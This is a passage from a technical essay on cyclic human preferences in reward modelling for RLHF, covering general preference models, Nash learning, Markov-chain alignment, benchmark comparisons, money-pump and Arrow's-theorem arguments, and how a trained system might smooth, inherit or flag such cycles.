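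Huang and colleagues argue that vectors of length 1 meet the condition if they are spread evenly across all directions, but nothing in training makes them do so. In a trained model, they measured an average vector of about (0.13, −0.51), which has a length of 0.53. A length of 0 would satisfy the condition, and a length of 1 would mean that all the vectors were identical. They acknowledge that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the ranking.

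A team can correct this after training. If $m_x$ and $m_y$ are the averages of $x$ and $y$ over a prompt's responses, subtracting them from every vector changes each comparison by a difference of two scores. Adding $\lambda(x_i m_y - y_i m_x)$ to each reward cancels that change, so the predictions stay the same. The separation between the reward and the cyclic term is then valid for that set of responses. Without this step, the size of the cyclic term does not measure how cyclic the preferences are.

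### Training a policy as a game

Standard RLHF trains a policy to increase expected reward, so training with a preference model that assigns no reward requires another objective. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets up a game in which two policies generate responses to the same prompt. The payoff is the probability that raters prefer the first policy's response. The aim is to find a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time, and game theory guarantees that one exists.

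In the three-response example, a policy that always produces A loses two thirds of the time to one that always produces C. The same problem affects B and C. A policy that produces each response a third of the time can't be beaten: an opponent who always answers with A ties against A, wins two thirds of the time against B and wins one third of the time against C, which averages to one half. The equal mix is the only solution. (Whether users should get a random choice is a question for the next section.)

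The solution is much less stable in the twenty-label example. With the recorded win rates, the unbeatable policy produces A 40 per cent of the time, B 7 per cent and C 53 per cent. C is the most common response, despite having the lowest average win rate, because it narrowly beats A. If two of the labels comparing A and C switched to A, A would win that comparison by 11 to 9. It would then beat both other responses, and the policy would produce only A.

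In practice the game includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as in standard RLHF. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, prove that with this penalty a small change in the preferences causes only a proportionate change in the policy. They also propose an alternative to the game. Their method starts with a response from the original model and repeatedly replaces it. The probability of moving from response $i$ to response $j$ is

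$$P(i \to j) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(j)\, e^{\,U(i,j)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $U(i,j)$ measures how strongly raters prefer $j$ to $i$. Such a process is a Markov chain, because each step depends only on the current response. After enough steps, the share of time it spends on each response settles down, and those shares define the new policy.

Suppose $U$ is the log-odds and the starting model produces the three responses equally often. In the three-response example, the chain at A is twice as likely to move to C as to stay, and half as likely to move to B as to stay. In the long run it visits all three equally often, matching the game. The table compares the methods on the twenty-label example, again with a starting model that produces each response equally often. The penalised game also uses log-odds. Any penalty has weight 1, which makes the optimisation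 much weaker than the 0.1 used earlier.

| Method | Shares of A, B, C | After two labels change sides |
|---|---|---|
| Game without a penalty | 40%, 7%, 53% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Game with a penalty | 51%, 18%, 31% | 57%, 16%, 27% |
| Markov chain | 46%, 25%, 30% | 51%, 22%, 27% |
| Bradley–Terry reward with a penalty | 51%, 27%, 22% | 57%, 26%, 18% |

With the original labels, the methods that use pairwise preferences rank C above B, while the Bradley–Terry reward ranks B above C. The penalty also prevents the jump caused by two labels, though a smaller penalty weight would allow some of it.

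Unlike the game, the Markov chain can improve on a particular response. Koriyama and Liang illustrate this with the same three-way cycle. A user who wants A and keeps drawing from the equal mix needs three draws on average. If the system instead always replaces the current response with the one that most raters prefer to it, the user gets A after two responses on average. Their paper is theoretical and leaves the implementation to future work. The hard part is sampling a whole text in proportion to how much raters would prefer it to the current one.

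### Why one round of training is not enough

Practical algorithms for the game work in rounds. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* samples several responses from the current policy, averages each response's score against the others, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Within a round, that average is an ordinary scalar reward. Koriyama and Liang prove that when the cyclic part is small, the first round of both the game and the Markov chain is close to standard RLHF with such an average as the reward. The cyclic part starts to matter in the second round because the comparison responses have changed, and most of its effect is already present by then.

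If the cyclic part is large, the policy can keep cycling from round to round. When it mostly produces A, C looks best, then a policy that mostly produces C makes B look best, and B makes A look best again. The convergence proofs in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* and in the study by Huang and colleagues therefore apply to the average of the policies from all rounds. A team that deploys only the last policy does not get that guarantee. Other algorithms make the last policy converge, but according to Koriyama and Liang they usually need an extra penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy, which makes sampling harder.

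### Perfect scores on constructed cycles

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* trained General Preference Models and Bradley–Terry models on four sets of constructed cycles, each with a few hundred cases. The General Preference Model predicted every preference correctly in all four sets. Bradley–Terry scored 50 per cent on one set, the same as guessing, and about 62 or 63 per cent on the others. No scalar reward could have scored above 67 per cent, because any strict ranking of three responses agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle.

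The test shows that the model can store a cycle. It is weaker evidence that the model can learn one from ordinary data, because training passed over these small sets 50 times and the test pairs came from the same sets. The cycles also arise because the criterion changes from one comparison to the next. The paper's appendix gives ratings for three answers to a request for the history of an arts centre in Mississippi.

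| Response | Instruction-following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

A beats B on honesty, B beats C on truthfulness, and C beats A on helpfulness. Recording these preferences without their criteria produces a cycle. But each criterion alone gives an order, with A and C tied on truthfulness, and the average of all four ratings puts C first, then A, then B. If the prompt named the criterion, each comparison would be for a different question, and a scalar reward for each question would fit them without a cycle.

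The paper offers this example as evidence that cycles can occur without a change of criterion. According to the paper, some evaluators would prefer A for its accuracy, some B for describing the right institution, and others C for its thoroughness. But those are three different reasons, and the paper doesn't report that anyone made the comparisons.

### Small gains on ordinary benchmarks

Huang and colleagues report average scores on RewardBench 2 with Gemma-2B-it as the base model. The hybrid model scores 57.63, the best General Preference Model 56.40 and Bradley–Terry 55.93, so the hybrid leads the better of the other two by 1.23 points. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its lead is 0.85 points, and the General Preference Model does no better than Bradley–Terry.

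They report no repeated runs, so it is hard to know how much of this is chance, but their own variations suggest a good deal could be. Removing the part that adjusts the cyclic scale to each prompt lowered the smaller hybrid model's average by 1.14 points in one configuration but raised the larger model's by 0.37 in another. They also highlight the hybrid's better results on questions with several equally good answers, but with the larger base model its lead over Bradley–Terry on those questions is 0.98 points, which appears to be the value of a single question.

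Baselines matter even more. On the original RewardBench, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reported 74.85 for Bradley–Terry with Gemma-2B-it and 80.33 for the two-number General Preference Model. When Huang and colleagues retrained both on a version of the same data, Bradley–Terry scored 79.76 and the General Preference Model 80.99. The gap shrank from 5.48 points to 1.23 because the baseline improved.

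Even a reliable gain on these benchmarks would not be evidence of real cycles, because the benchmarks' correct answers rank a good response above worse ones, and a scalar reward can represent that ranking perfectly. The extra numbers might help by absorbing contradictory training labels that would otherwise distort the reward, or simply by making the model more flexible. Neither study reports how many cycles its training data contain, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

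The effect on trained policies is also mixed. Policies trained with the General Preference Model won more comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 than those trained with Bradley–Terry, but wrote longer responses. In one set of runs with a 2B preference model, the General Preference Model policy had a third-round win rate of 48.3 per cent, against 44.2 per cent for Bradley–Terry, and its responses averaged 2,582 tokens, against 2,151. After correcting for length, its win rate was lower, at 37.7 per cent against 42.2 per cent.

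Huang and colleagues got their best results with a schedule that changes the weights of the scalar and cyclic parts from round to round. With the larger preference model, the length-corrected win rate was 41.9 per cent, compared with 40.6 for both fixed weights and Bradley–Terry. In the first round, the schedule doubles the weight of the scalar part and sets the cyclic part's weight to zero. By the third and last round, the cyclic part has only about 0.4 of its normal weight. The reverse schedule, which emphasises the cyclic part early, scored 38.7. This suggests that real cycles are not driving the improvement, since it was largest when the cyclic part had little weight in training.

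### When the extra machinery pays

Better evidence comes from predicting real contests. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2026) fits a related model that also allows cycles but limits the overall complexity of the table of log-odds. On match results held out from fitting, the model correctly predicted 76.6 per cent of professional matches in the strategy game StarCraft II, against 71.3 for Bradley–Terry. For men's professional tennis, it predicted 65.2 per cent correctly, against 65.8 for Bradley–Terry.

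Lee and Chen suggest that StarCraft players can choose among units and strategies that counter one another, while top tennis players can't have an obvious weakness. The extra flexibility helped a lot where there was a plausible source of cycles, and slightly reduced accuracy where there was not. Their datasets had 1,958 and 723 players, each appearing in many matches, so the model could learn a player's style from other matches. A newly sampled response has no such history, so a preference model has to infer from the text alone which responses will form a cycle. It can do this only if similar cycles recur across prompts.

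This suggests that a model that represents cycles is worth trying on reward-model data if the audit finds cycles that persist when the comparisons are relabeled, separating criteria, raters and instructions does not remove them, and the model predicts preferences on unseen prompts better than Bradley–Terry. The training set also needs comparisons that form loops within a prompt, which rules out data like HelpSteer2.

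The comparison on unseen prompts should use complete loops and measure loss as well as accuracy. Suppose one prompt in ten had a cycle in which each response beat the next two-thirds of the time, and the rest fitted Bradley–Terry. A perfect model's average loss would then be only 0.0057 nats per label lower than a Bradley–Terry model's. Detecting that difference 80 per cent of the time would take about 2,100 independent labels, or more if several came from the same prompt. A team that knows which prompts to check can test only those and will need far fewer labels.

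The vectors add little computation when running the model. Most of the work is in collecting loops, confirming the cycles and training the policy over several rounds. A team that plans only one round, or that will rank responses by their average score, will turn the pairwise preferences back into a scalar reward and lose most of the benefit of that work.

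## Should an aligned system inherit, smooth or flag a cycle?

Even if a cycle survives relabelling and the other checks, and the team has a model that could represent it, someone still has to decide how the trained system should respond to the prompt that produced it. The raters' preferences don't settle this, because whichever response the system gives, most raters would prefer another.

In the three-response example, A is the most accurate, B the clearest and C the briefest, and two thirds of raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A system that inherits the cycle may draft two responses and show the one raters would prefer, so a user gets A when the drafts are A and B, but C when they are A and C. It may instead pick one of the three at random, so a user who asks twice may get different answers. A system that smooths the cycle gives everyone the same response, say A, whatever the other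 drafts were. A system that flags the cycle tells the user that the most accurate explanation is also the hardest to follow, or asks which quality matters most.

### The money-pump argument for smoothing

The best-known objection to cyclic preferences is that they can cost their owner money. In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes imagine a Mr S. choosing between jobs as a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 and an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step in rank is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. A department head charges him $25 to move from assistant to associate and another $25 to become a full professor, then offers him the assistant job again for a further payment.

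Mr S. could avoid this by thinking ahead. Suppose he holds A and knows he will be offered three trades in order: A for C, C for B, and B plus a small fee for A. He would accept the last trade, since he prefers A to B by more than the fee. If he accepts the second trade, he will therefore end up with A minus the fee, and he prefers C to that. So he accepts the first trade, refuses the second, and keeps C without paying anything.

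A cleverer exploiter can still take money from people who think ahead. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) describes a pump that works on them because the exploiter persists after a refusal. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) rejects as implausible that pump's assumption that people would go on trusting their own rationality after an irrational choice, and presents a pump that doesn't need it. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) sets out such a pump in three offers to someone who holds A, where accepting any offer ends the dealing.

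1. Pay a small fee and keep A.
2. If you refused that, swap A for B.
3. If you refused that too, swap A for C.

At the last offer, the holder would take C. Refusing the swap for B therefore leads to C, and the holder prefers B to C, so they would take B. So refusing to pay the fee leads to B. The holder prefers A minus a small fee to B, so if they think ahead correctly, they will pay for A, which they already had.

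To get from this payment to the conclusion that the preferences are irrational, Gustafsson needs several premises:

- Someone who prefers one thing to another would pay at least a little to get it.
- Only the options that are still open should affect a choice.
- Rational people correctly predict their later choices, at least as long as they have made no irrational ones.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
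- The sequence of offers is possible.
- If some preferences force an irrational choice in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation, however unlikely the bad one is.

Critics usually attack the premise about open options. A "resolute" person plans at the start to refuse all three offers and then does so, keeping A for free. Gustafsson replies that at the last offer this person would choose A over C despite preferring C, when the reason for the plan no longer applies. If making the plan changes the person's preferences so that they now want A most, they keep A for free only by giving up the cycle, which is what the argument recommends.

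Even if every premise holds, the argument doesn't determine which preference in the cycle to give up. All six orders of A, B and C stop the money pump, and so does treating the three as equal.

### Does it apply to a system that trades nothing?

A chatbot that answers a question doesn't own A, and nobody offers to trade it for something else. Gustafsson thinks this doesn't matter, because one possible money pump is enough to make the preferences irrational. But he notes that the argument isn't meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects, so a developer worried about those effects has to look for them in the work the system actually does.

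Some of that work does resemble trading. Suppose an assistant keeps revising its draft as long as a judge prefers one of the alternatives. It replaces A with C, C with B and B with A, and each step uses computing time. An agent that makes bookings for a user could run up cancellation fees the same way. A limit on revisions, or a ban on returning to an earlier draft, stops the loss. Gustafsson would count such a limit as an extra option that the original problem leaves out, but in software the option usually exists and is easy to add. The result is still just as arbitrary, though. With a limit of two revisions, a system that starts from A stops at B, and one that starts from B stops at C.

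Davidson and colleagues also gave an argument against cycles that doesn't involve trades. They define a choice as rational if the chooser prefers no other option to the one chosen. In a cycle, the chooser prefers some other option to each one, so no choice is rational, whether the chooser is Mr S or a chatbot.

That doesn't make every response acceptable. Gustafsson discusses a weaker rule, the uncovered-choice rule, which excludes a response only if some other response beats it and also beats everything it beats. Suppose we add a copy of A with several typos, which still beats B and loses to C. The rule excludes the copy because A beats both the copy and B. It permits A, B and C because no response that beats one of them also beats everything it beats. For example, C beats A but loses to B, which A beats. A system that inherits or flags a cycle can use this rule to decide which responses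 to keep.

### Could "better than" itself be cyclic?

Smoothing assumes that a cycle contains a mistake. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin deny this for some cycles. Their best-known cases are spectrum arguments. *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (Nebel, 2018) describes one that Rachels devised. Outcome A is a year of excruciating agony. Outcome B is two years of slightly milder pain, C is four years of pain slightly milder again, and so on to Z, which is $2^{25}$ years (about 34 million) of something like a hangnail. Each outcome seems better than the next, because making the pain slightly milder isn't worth doubling its duration. Yet Z seems better than A to many people.

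Rachels (1998) accepts all of these judgements and rejects transitivity, arguing that pains of enormously different intensity differ in kind. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Horta*, gives a more general explanation: the factors that matter in judging an outcome can depend on what we compare it with. Adding up pain over time seems right when we compare neighbours in the spectrum, but not when we compare its two ends. Temkin sees no contradiction in this, just as there is none if John loves Mary and Mary loves Tim but John doesn't love Tim.

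Temkin's argument closely fits the raters who judged A against B on accuracy, B against C on clarity and C against A on brevity. If he is right, all three verdicts could be correct, in which case smoothing would replace a correct verdict with a false one.

Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, holds that "better than" logically cannot form a cycle, because all comparatives are transitive, as "taller than" is. Nebel reports Temkin's response that one sense of "better than" may be transitive by definition, but another important relation need not be.

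Nebel's own objection doesn't assume transitivity. It assumes that anything worse than something bad is also bad, which is harder to deny. Suppose we add enough ecstasy to every outcome in the spectrum to make A neutral overall. Some later outcome, say D, is still bad. Each outcome after D seems worse than the one before, so they must all be bad, including Z. But A seems worse than Z, so A must be bad too, which contradicts the assumption that A is neutral. More generally, if any outcome in a cycle of betterness is bad, they all are.

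Some psychologists and philosophers explain the judgements instead of defending them. In *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity of "better than"*, Voorhoeve attributes them partly to similarity-based decision-making, in which people disregard an attribute when two options look alike on it. Neighbouring pains feel about equally intense, so people decide by duration. This resembles the threshold rule that Tversky designed his gambles to elicit, and it suggests that the comparisons between neighbours are the ones to doubt. Nebel tentatively treats the spectrum as a version of the paradox of the heap, where many steps that each look harmless add up to a false conclusion.

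The dispute over transitivity matters less for a reward model than it may seem, because Temkin largely agrees with his critic Oscar Horta that giving up transitivity doesn't help anyone choose. Temkin thinks that if no answer exists, that is worth knowing. His view therefore supports keeping a record of the cycle, but it doesn't favour random answers over a fixed one.

### Being faithful to what people prefer

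Broome's claim is about what is better, and he says explicitly that he doesn't assume this is necessarily connected to what people prefer. Preference labels record what people prefer. A developer can therefore agree with him that betterness has no cycles and still want a model that predicts people's choices correctly, including cyclic ones. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, expect measured preferences to become less reliably transitive as the setting in which people express them gets more complex.

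Inheriting a cycle is easiest to defend when the user has only two options. Suppose someone has written drafts C and A and asks which one readers would prefer. A system that inherits the cycle will answer C, agreeing with two thirds of the raters, while one that has smoothed the cycle into the order A, B, C will answer A and agree with one third. B is irrelevant to the question. The user would see the inconsistency only if they also asked about the other two pairs.

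Before inheriting a cycle, a system should check that its description of the options is complete. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. This person dislikes being a coward, and staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. Once the description includes cowardice, "staying at home" becomes two different outcomes and the cycle disappears. Davidson and colleagues handle changes of mind similarly, by treating the same option at two times as two options.

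Distinguishing outcomes by their context can explain away any cycle unless something limits it. Gustafsson counts two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. In comparison data, it can clearly be rational to care whether the reader is a child or a biology student, but probably not whether the rejected draft was B or C, although Temkin would say that this sometimes matters too.

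### When the preferences belong to a group

So far the preferences have belonged to one person. For a Condorcet cycle, where each rater is consistent and only the majority is cyclic, the main result is Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). It concerns methods for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists what Arrow asked of such a method:

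- It works for any set of consistent individual rankings.
- It always produces an order, never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- No single person's preferences always decide.
- The group's choice between X and Y depends only on how people rank X against Y.

Arrow proved that no method can meet all of these requirements, so every rule for smoothing Condorcet cycles must fail at least one. Majority voting on each pair fails only the requirement to produce an order. Bradley–Terry fitting always produces an order (with ties), but it fails the last requirement, which is why adding a near-copy of B to the three-response cycle put A ahead of C. Deleting the weakest link fails the same requirement, because the labels on the other two pairs then decide between A and C.

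According to the Public Choice Society (2024), people took Arrow to have shown that democracy, understood as majority voting, could not work. James Buchanan thought this was the wrong standard for a group. In a 1954 article that DBx (2017) quotes in *Quotation of the Day*, he wrote that voting and markets rest on a philosophy of individualism "which presumes no social utility". Cyclic preferences may be a sign of confusion in a person but not in a group, because a group has no mind. In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter published online by Econlib, Buchanan and Gordon Tullock likewise treat the individual as the only real decision-maker, and see little reason to require group decisions to be rational unless one thinks of the group as an organism.

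If Buchanan is right, the money-pump argument no longer applies to Condorcet cycles, since nobody in the three-response example has irrational preferences. That doesn't mean a system should inherit these cycles. A parliament with cyclic majorities can pass one law this year and replace it the next, so no group has to lose permanently, but a trained model applies the result of one round of voting to every user until somebody retrains it.

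Another problem is who arranges the votes. Suppose the three specialists choose a response by knockout, with the winner of the first vote facing the remaining response.

| First vote | Winner | Faces | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | C | C |
| B against C | B | A | A |
| C against A | C | B | B |

In a knockout among three responses that form a cycle, the last to enter always wins, so whoever sets the order picks the winner without changing any votes. Political scientists call this agenda control. It can happen unintentionally in a machine-learning pipeline if the knockout follows the order in which the software generated the drafts. Choosing which pairs raters compare most often has the same effect on a fitted reward. A team can randomise the order of the knockout, but that amounts to picking one of the three responses at random, each with an equal chance.

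### Is a random answer a fair one?

Broome's account of fairness offers a reasonable argument for drawing lots. He holds that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, and that this explains why lotteries can be fair. The three specialists have equal claims and the system can give only one response, so giving each an equal chance seems right.

If the system always gives A, users who care about accuracy get their favourite answer, users who care about brevity get their second choice, and users who care about clarity get their last. If it instead picks among the three answers at random with equal odds, every user gets their first, second and last choices a third of the time each. This stops the same people from losing every time, but the average result is the same. Asking users what they want would give all of them their favourite.

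Nash training, which looks for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time, leads to an equal draw in this example. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* presents such mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, and proves that it happens exactly when no response beats every other by majority. With three raters, the chance that some response does so shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ responses, so quadrupling the responses halves it. (Like the paper's result on cycles, this holds for any Luce model whose weights stay between two fixed limits, even if one response has a much larger weight than the others.)

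The mixture depends on the majorities, though, not on the size of each minority. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two responses. If 51 per cent of raters prefer the first, Nash training and ordinary reward maximisation both give everyone that response, and if the share falls to 49 per cent, both give everyone the second.

Nash training can also produce a response less often when that response does better. In the twenty-label example, it produced A 40 per cent of the time. If A had beaten B by 20 to 0 instead of 18 to 2, A's share would fall to 35 per cent and C's would rise from 53 to 59. C is in the mixture because it beats A, and B's heavier defeat makes C safer to play.

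Kim and colleagues propose two requirements to replace this. Population-proportional alignment requires the system to give each group's favourite response with a probability of at least a set fraction of the group's share of the population. Population-bounded manipulability limits how often a group can get its favourite by misreporting its preferences, with a cap that rises with the group's size. The simplest rule that meets both is random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and gives that rater's favourite response.

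A team cannot always apply that rule to pairwise data, because populations with different favourites can produce identical win rates. The data do set limits. Everyone whose favourite is A prefers A to both B and C, so A's group can be no larger than A's lowest win rate:

$$w_A \le \min\{P(A \succ B),\, P(A \succ C)\}.$$

In the three-response example, this caps each group at one third. The groups must add up to the whole population, so each is exactly one third and the equal draw is proportional. In the twenty-label example, the caps are 45 per cent for A, 10 per cent for B and 20 per cent for C. These add up to only 75 per cent, so no group shares can stay within the caps and cover the whole population, and a lottery cannot be proportional to them.

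When the data are less clear-cut, Kim and colleagues work out which shares are possible and build a policy close to them. They also add a setting that trades proportionality against choosing the response that beats every other by majority, when one exists. Their version of proportionality counts only first choices, so it could leave out a response that everybody ranks second and nobody dislikes.

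### Where everyone needs the same answer

Choosing a response at random is a bad idea when one of the options is dangerous. Suppose raters judge replies to a request about a toxic chemical. Majorities prefer a partial answer to a refusal, a refusal to full instructions, and full instructions to a partial answer. If the system gives each reply a third of the time, someone who asks ten times has a 98 per cent chance of getting the full instructions at least once. Even if the system gives full instructions only 5 per cent of the time, 45 attempts are enough for a 90 per cent chance. A proportional rule doesn't solve this, because it deliberately gives small groups a share of the responses.

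Raters think the partial answer is worse than the full instructions, and a refusal is worse than the partial answer. By Nebel's principle, if the full instructions are unacceptable, then so are the other two. Anyone who is sure that refusing is acceptable and that the full instructions aren't must conclude that at least one of these comparisons doesn't reflect what is acceptable. The team should first exclude unacceptable responses under a stated policy, then apply any mixing only to the rest.

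Consistency can also matter when no danger is involved. Two applicants in the same circumstances should get the same answer on whether they qualify for a benefit, and two students should get the same mark for the same essay. An agent writing a long program needs to keep to one convention throughout, even if programmers' preferences among three conventions form a cycle. In these cases, smoothing is right even when the cycle is real, and publishing a reason for the chosen order matters more than finding the perfect order.

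### What a flag should contain

A flag begins as an entry in the dataset. It needs the prompt and the responses, the count for each pair in each presentation order, and the result of the test for a population cycle. It should also record the raters' identities or groups, the criteria they gave, and the version of the instructions. Finally, it should record the suspected cause, how the system will treat the prompt, and who chose that treatment.

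The team that trains the model needs the counts from a flag, and whoever writes the policy on how the system should behave needs a plain description of the conflict, such as "raters split between accuracy, clarity and brevity". An auditor should be able to see every decision to smooth. Users don't need the statistics, but they should be able to find out what the system will favour. Lambert and colleagues recommend showing users a model's intended preferences and suggest documenting training choices in published "reward reports". They also want developers to say whether they count disagreement between annotators as noise or signal, and each flag records that answer for one prompt.

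Leaving a flagged cycle out of the training data means the reward model scores the three responses based on their features. Recording the pairs as ties instead means the aligned system produces the three responses in the same proportions as the starting model.

A more useful step is to write a fourth response, D, which states the trade-off or asks the user about it, and have raters compare D with A, B and C. If most raters prefer D to each of the others, a scalar reward can rank D highest, and the cycle among A, B and C no longer affects which response is chosen. If most raters prefer one of the others to D, the team learns that flagging this prompt to users is a mistake. Raters should imagine that they need the answer, because a question doesn't inconvenience someone who is only judging it.

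**At use.** The system has four ways to act on a flag:

- Ask, if one short question would settle the matter. "Is this for a child or a biology class?" is worth asking before a long explanation.
- Present alternatives, if they are short enough to read together, as with three possible titles for an essay.
- Abstain from recommending, if the user wants to know which option is best and the answer depends on values that only the user can weigh. The system can still give the facts about each.
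- Refer to a stated policy, if everyone has to get the same answer.

In an automated task with no user to ask, the system can choose a default and note the choice in its log.

### What flags cost

Real cycles may be rare, in which case most flags will be false alarms. Suppose 2 per cent of 10,000 prompts have a population cycle, and the test catches 80 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of the other prompts. It will flag 160 real cycles and 490 false ones, so only about a quarter of the flags will be right. A stricter test would raise that fraction but miss more real cycles, unless raters supplied more labels. A loose threshold is fine for flags stored in a database, because they are easy to check later, but a flag that changes what users see should require more evidence.

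Flagging cycles can also make a system evasive. If D-type responses earn high rewards on flagged prompts, the system may learn to give them on prompts that have a plainly best answer, such as a question about why the sky is blue. A team can check for this by measuring how often the system hedges or asks a question on a set of prompts with no cycle.

The least visible drawback of flagging is that the choice of threshold and prior affects which conflicts users hear about. In the twenty-label example, the probability of a population cycle was 67 per cent under one prior and 24 per cent under another. If the system flags anything above 50 per cent, it would tell users about the conflict in the first case and silently give everyone A in the second. Whoever chose the prior has then decided whether the people who prefer C to A get any notice, probably without thinking of it as a decision about values.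 Thresholds can reasonably vary with the stakes, since a conflict over medical advice matters more than one over recipes, but the team should write them down before checking which prompts they flag.

### Fitting the treatment to the cause

Much of the disagreement between these positions fades once the team knows where a cycle came from.

| Cause | What users should get | What the record should keep |
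|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | One answer, after relabelling | Old and new counts |
| Order of presentation | One answer, after balancing the order | Counts for each order |
| Changing instructions or missing context | The answer for their context, or a question about it | The context of each label |
| Raters with different priorities | A question or a short menu; a proportional draw if nobody can ask; a stated policy if everyone needs the same answer | The groups and their estimated sizes |
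| One person who compares criterion by criterion | That person's choice if there are only two options, otherwise the trade-off | The person's answers before and after seeing the cycle |
| No settled preference | Any of the responses | A tie |

The row about a single person is the hardest. Gustafsson would tell this person to give up one of the preferences in the cycle, while Temkin would say that they may not need to give up any. An assistant can avoid taking a side by showing the person all three pairwise choices together and asking whether they want to change any. If they do, their new order is a better guide than one picked by an algorithm. If they stand by all three, the assistant can follow each choice when only those two options are available, and explain that they have no favourite for it to follow when all three options are.

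The team often won't know what caused a cycle, because the dataset lacks rater identities or repeated labels. It still has to ship something, and a fixed answer usually causes users the least trouble. Keeping the original labels and the flag alongside the smoothed order is a sensible precaution, because it lets a later team with better data undo the choice.
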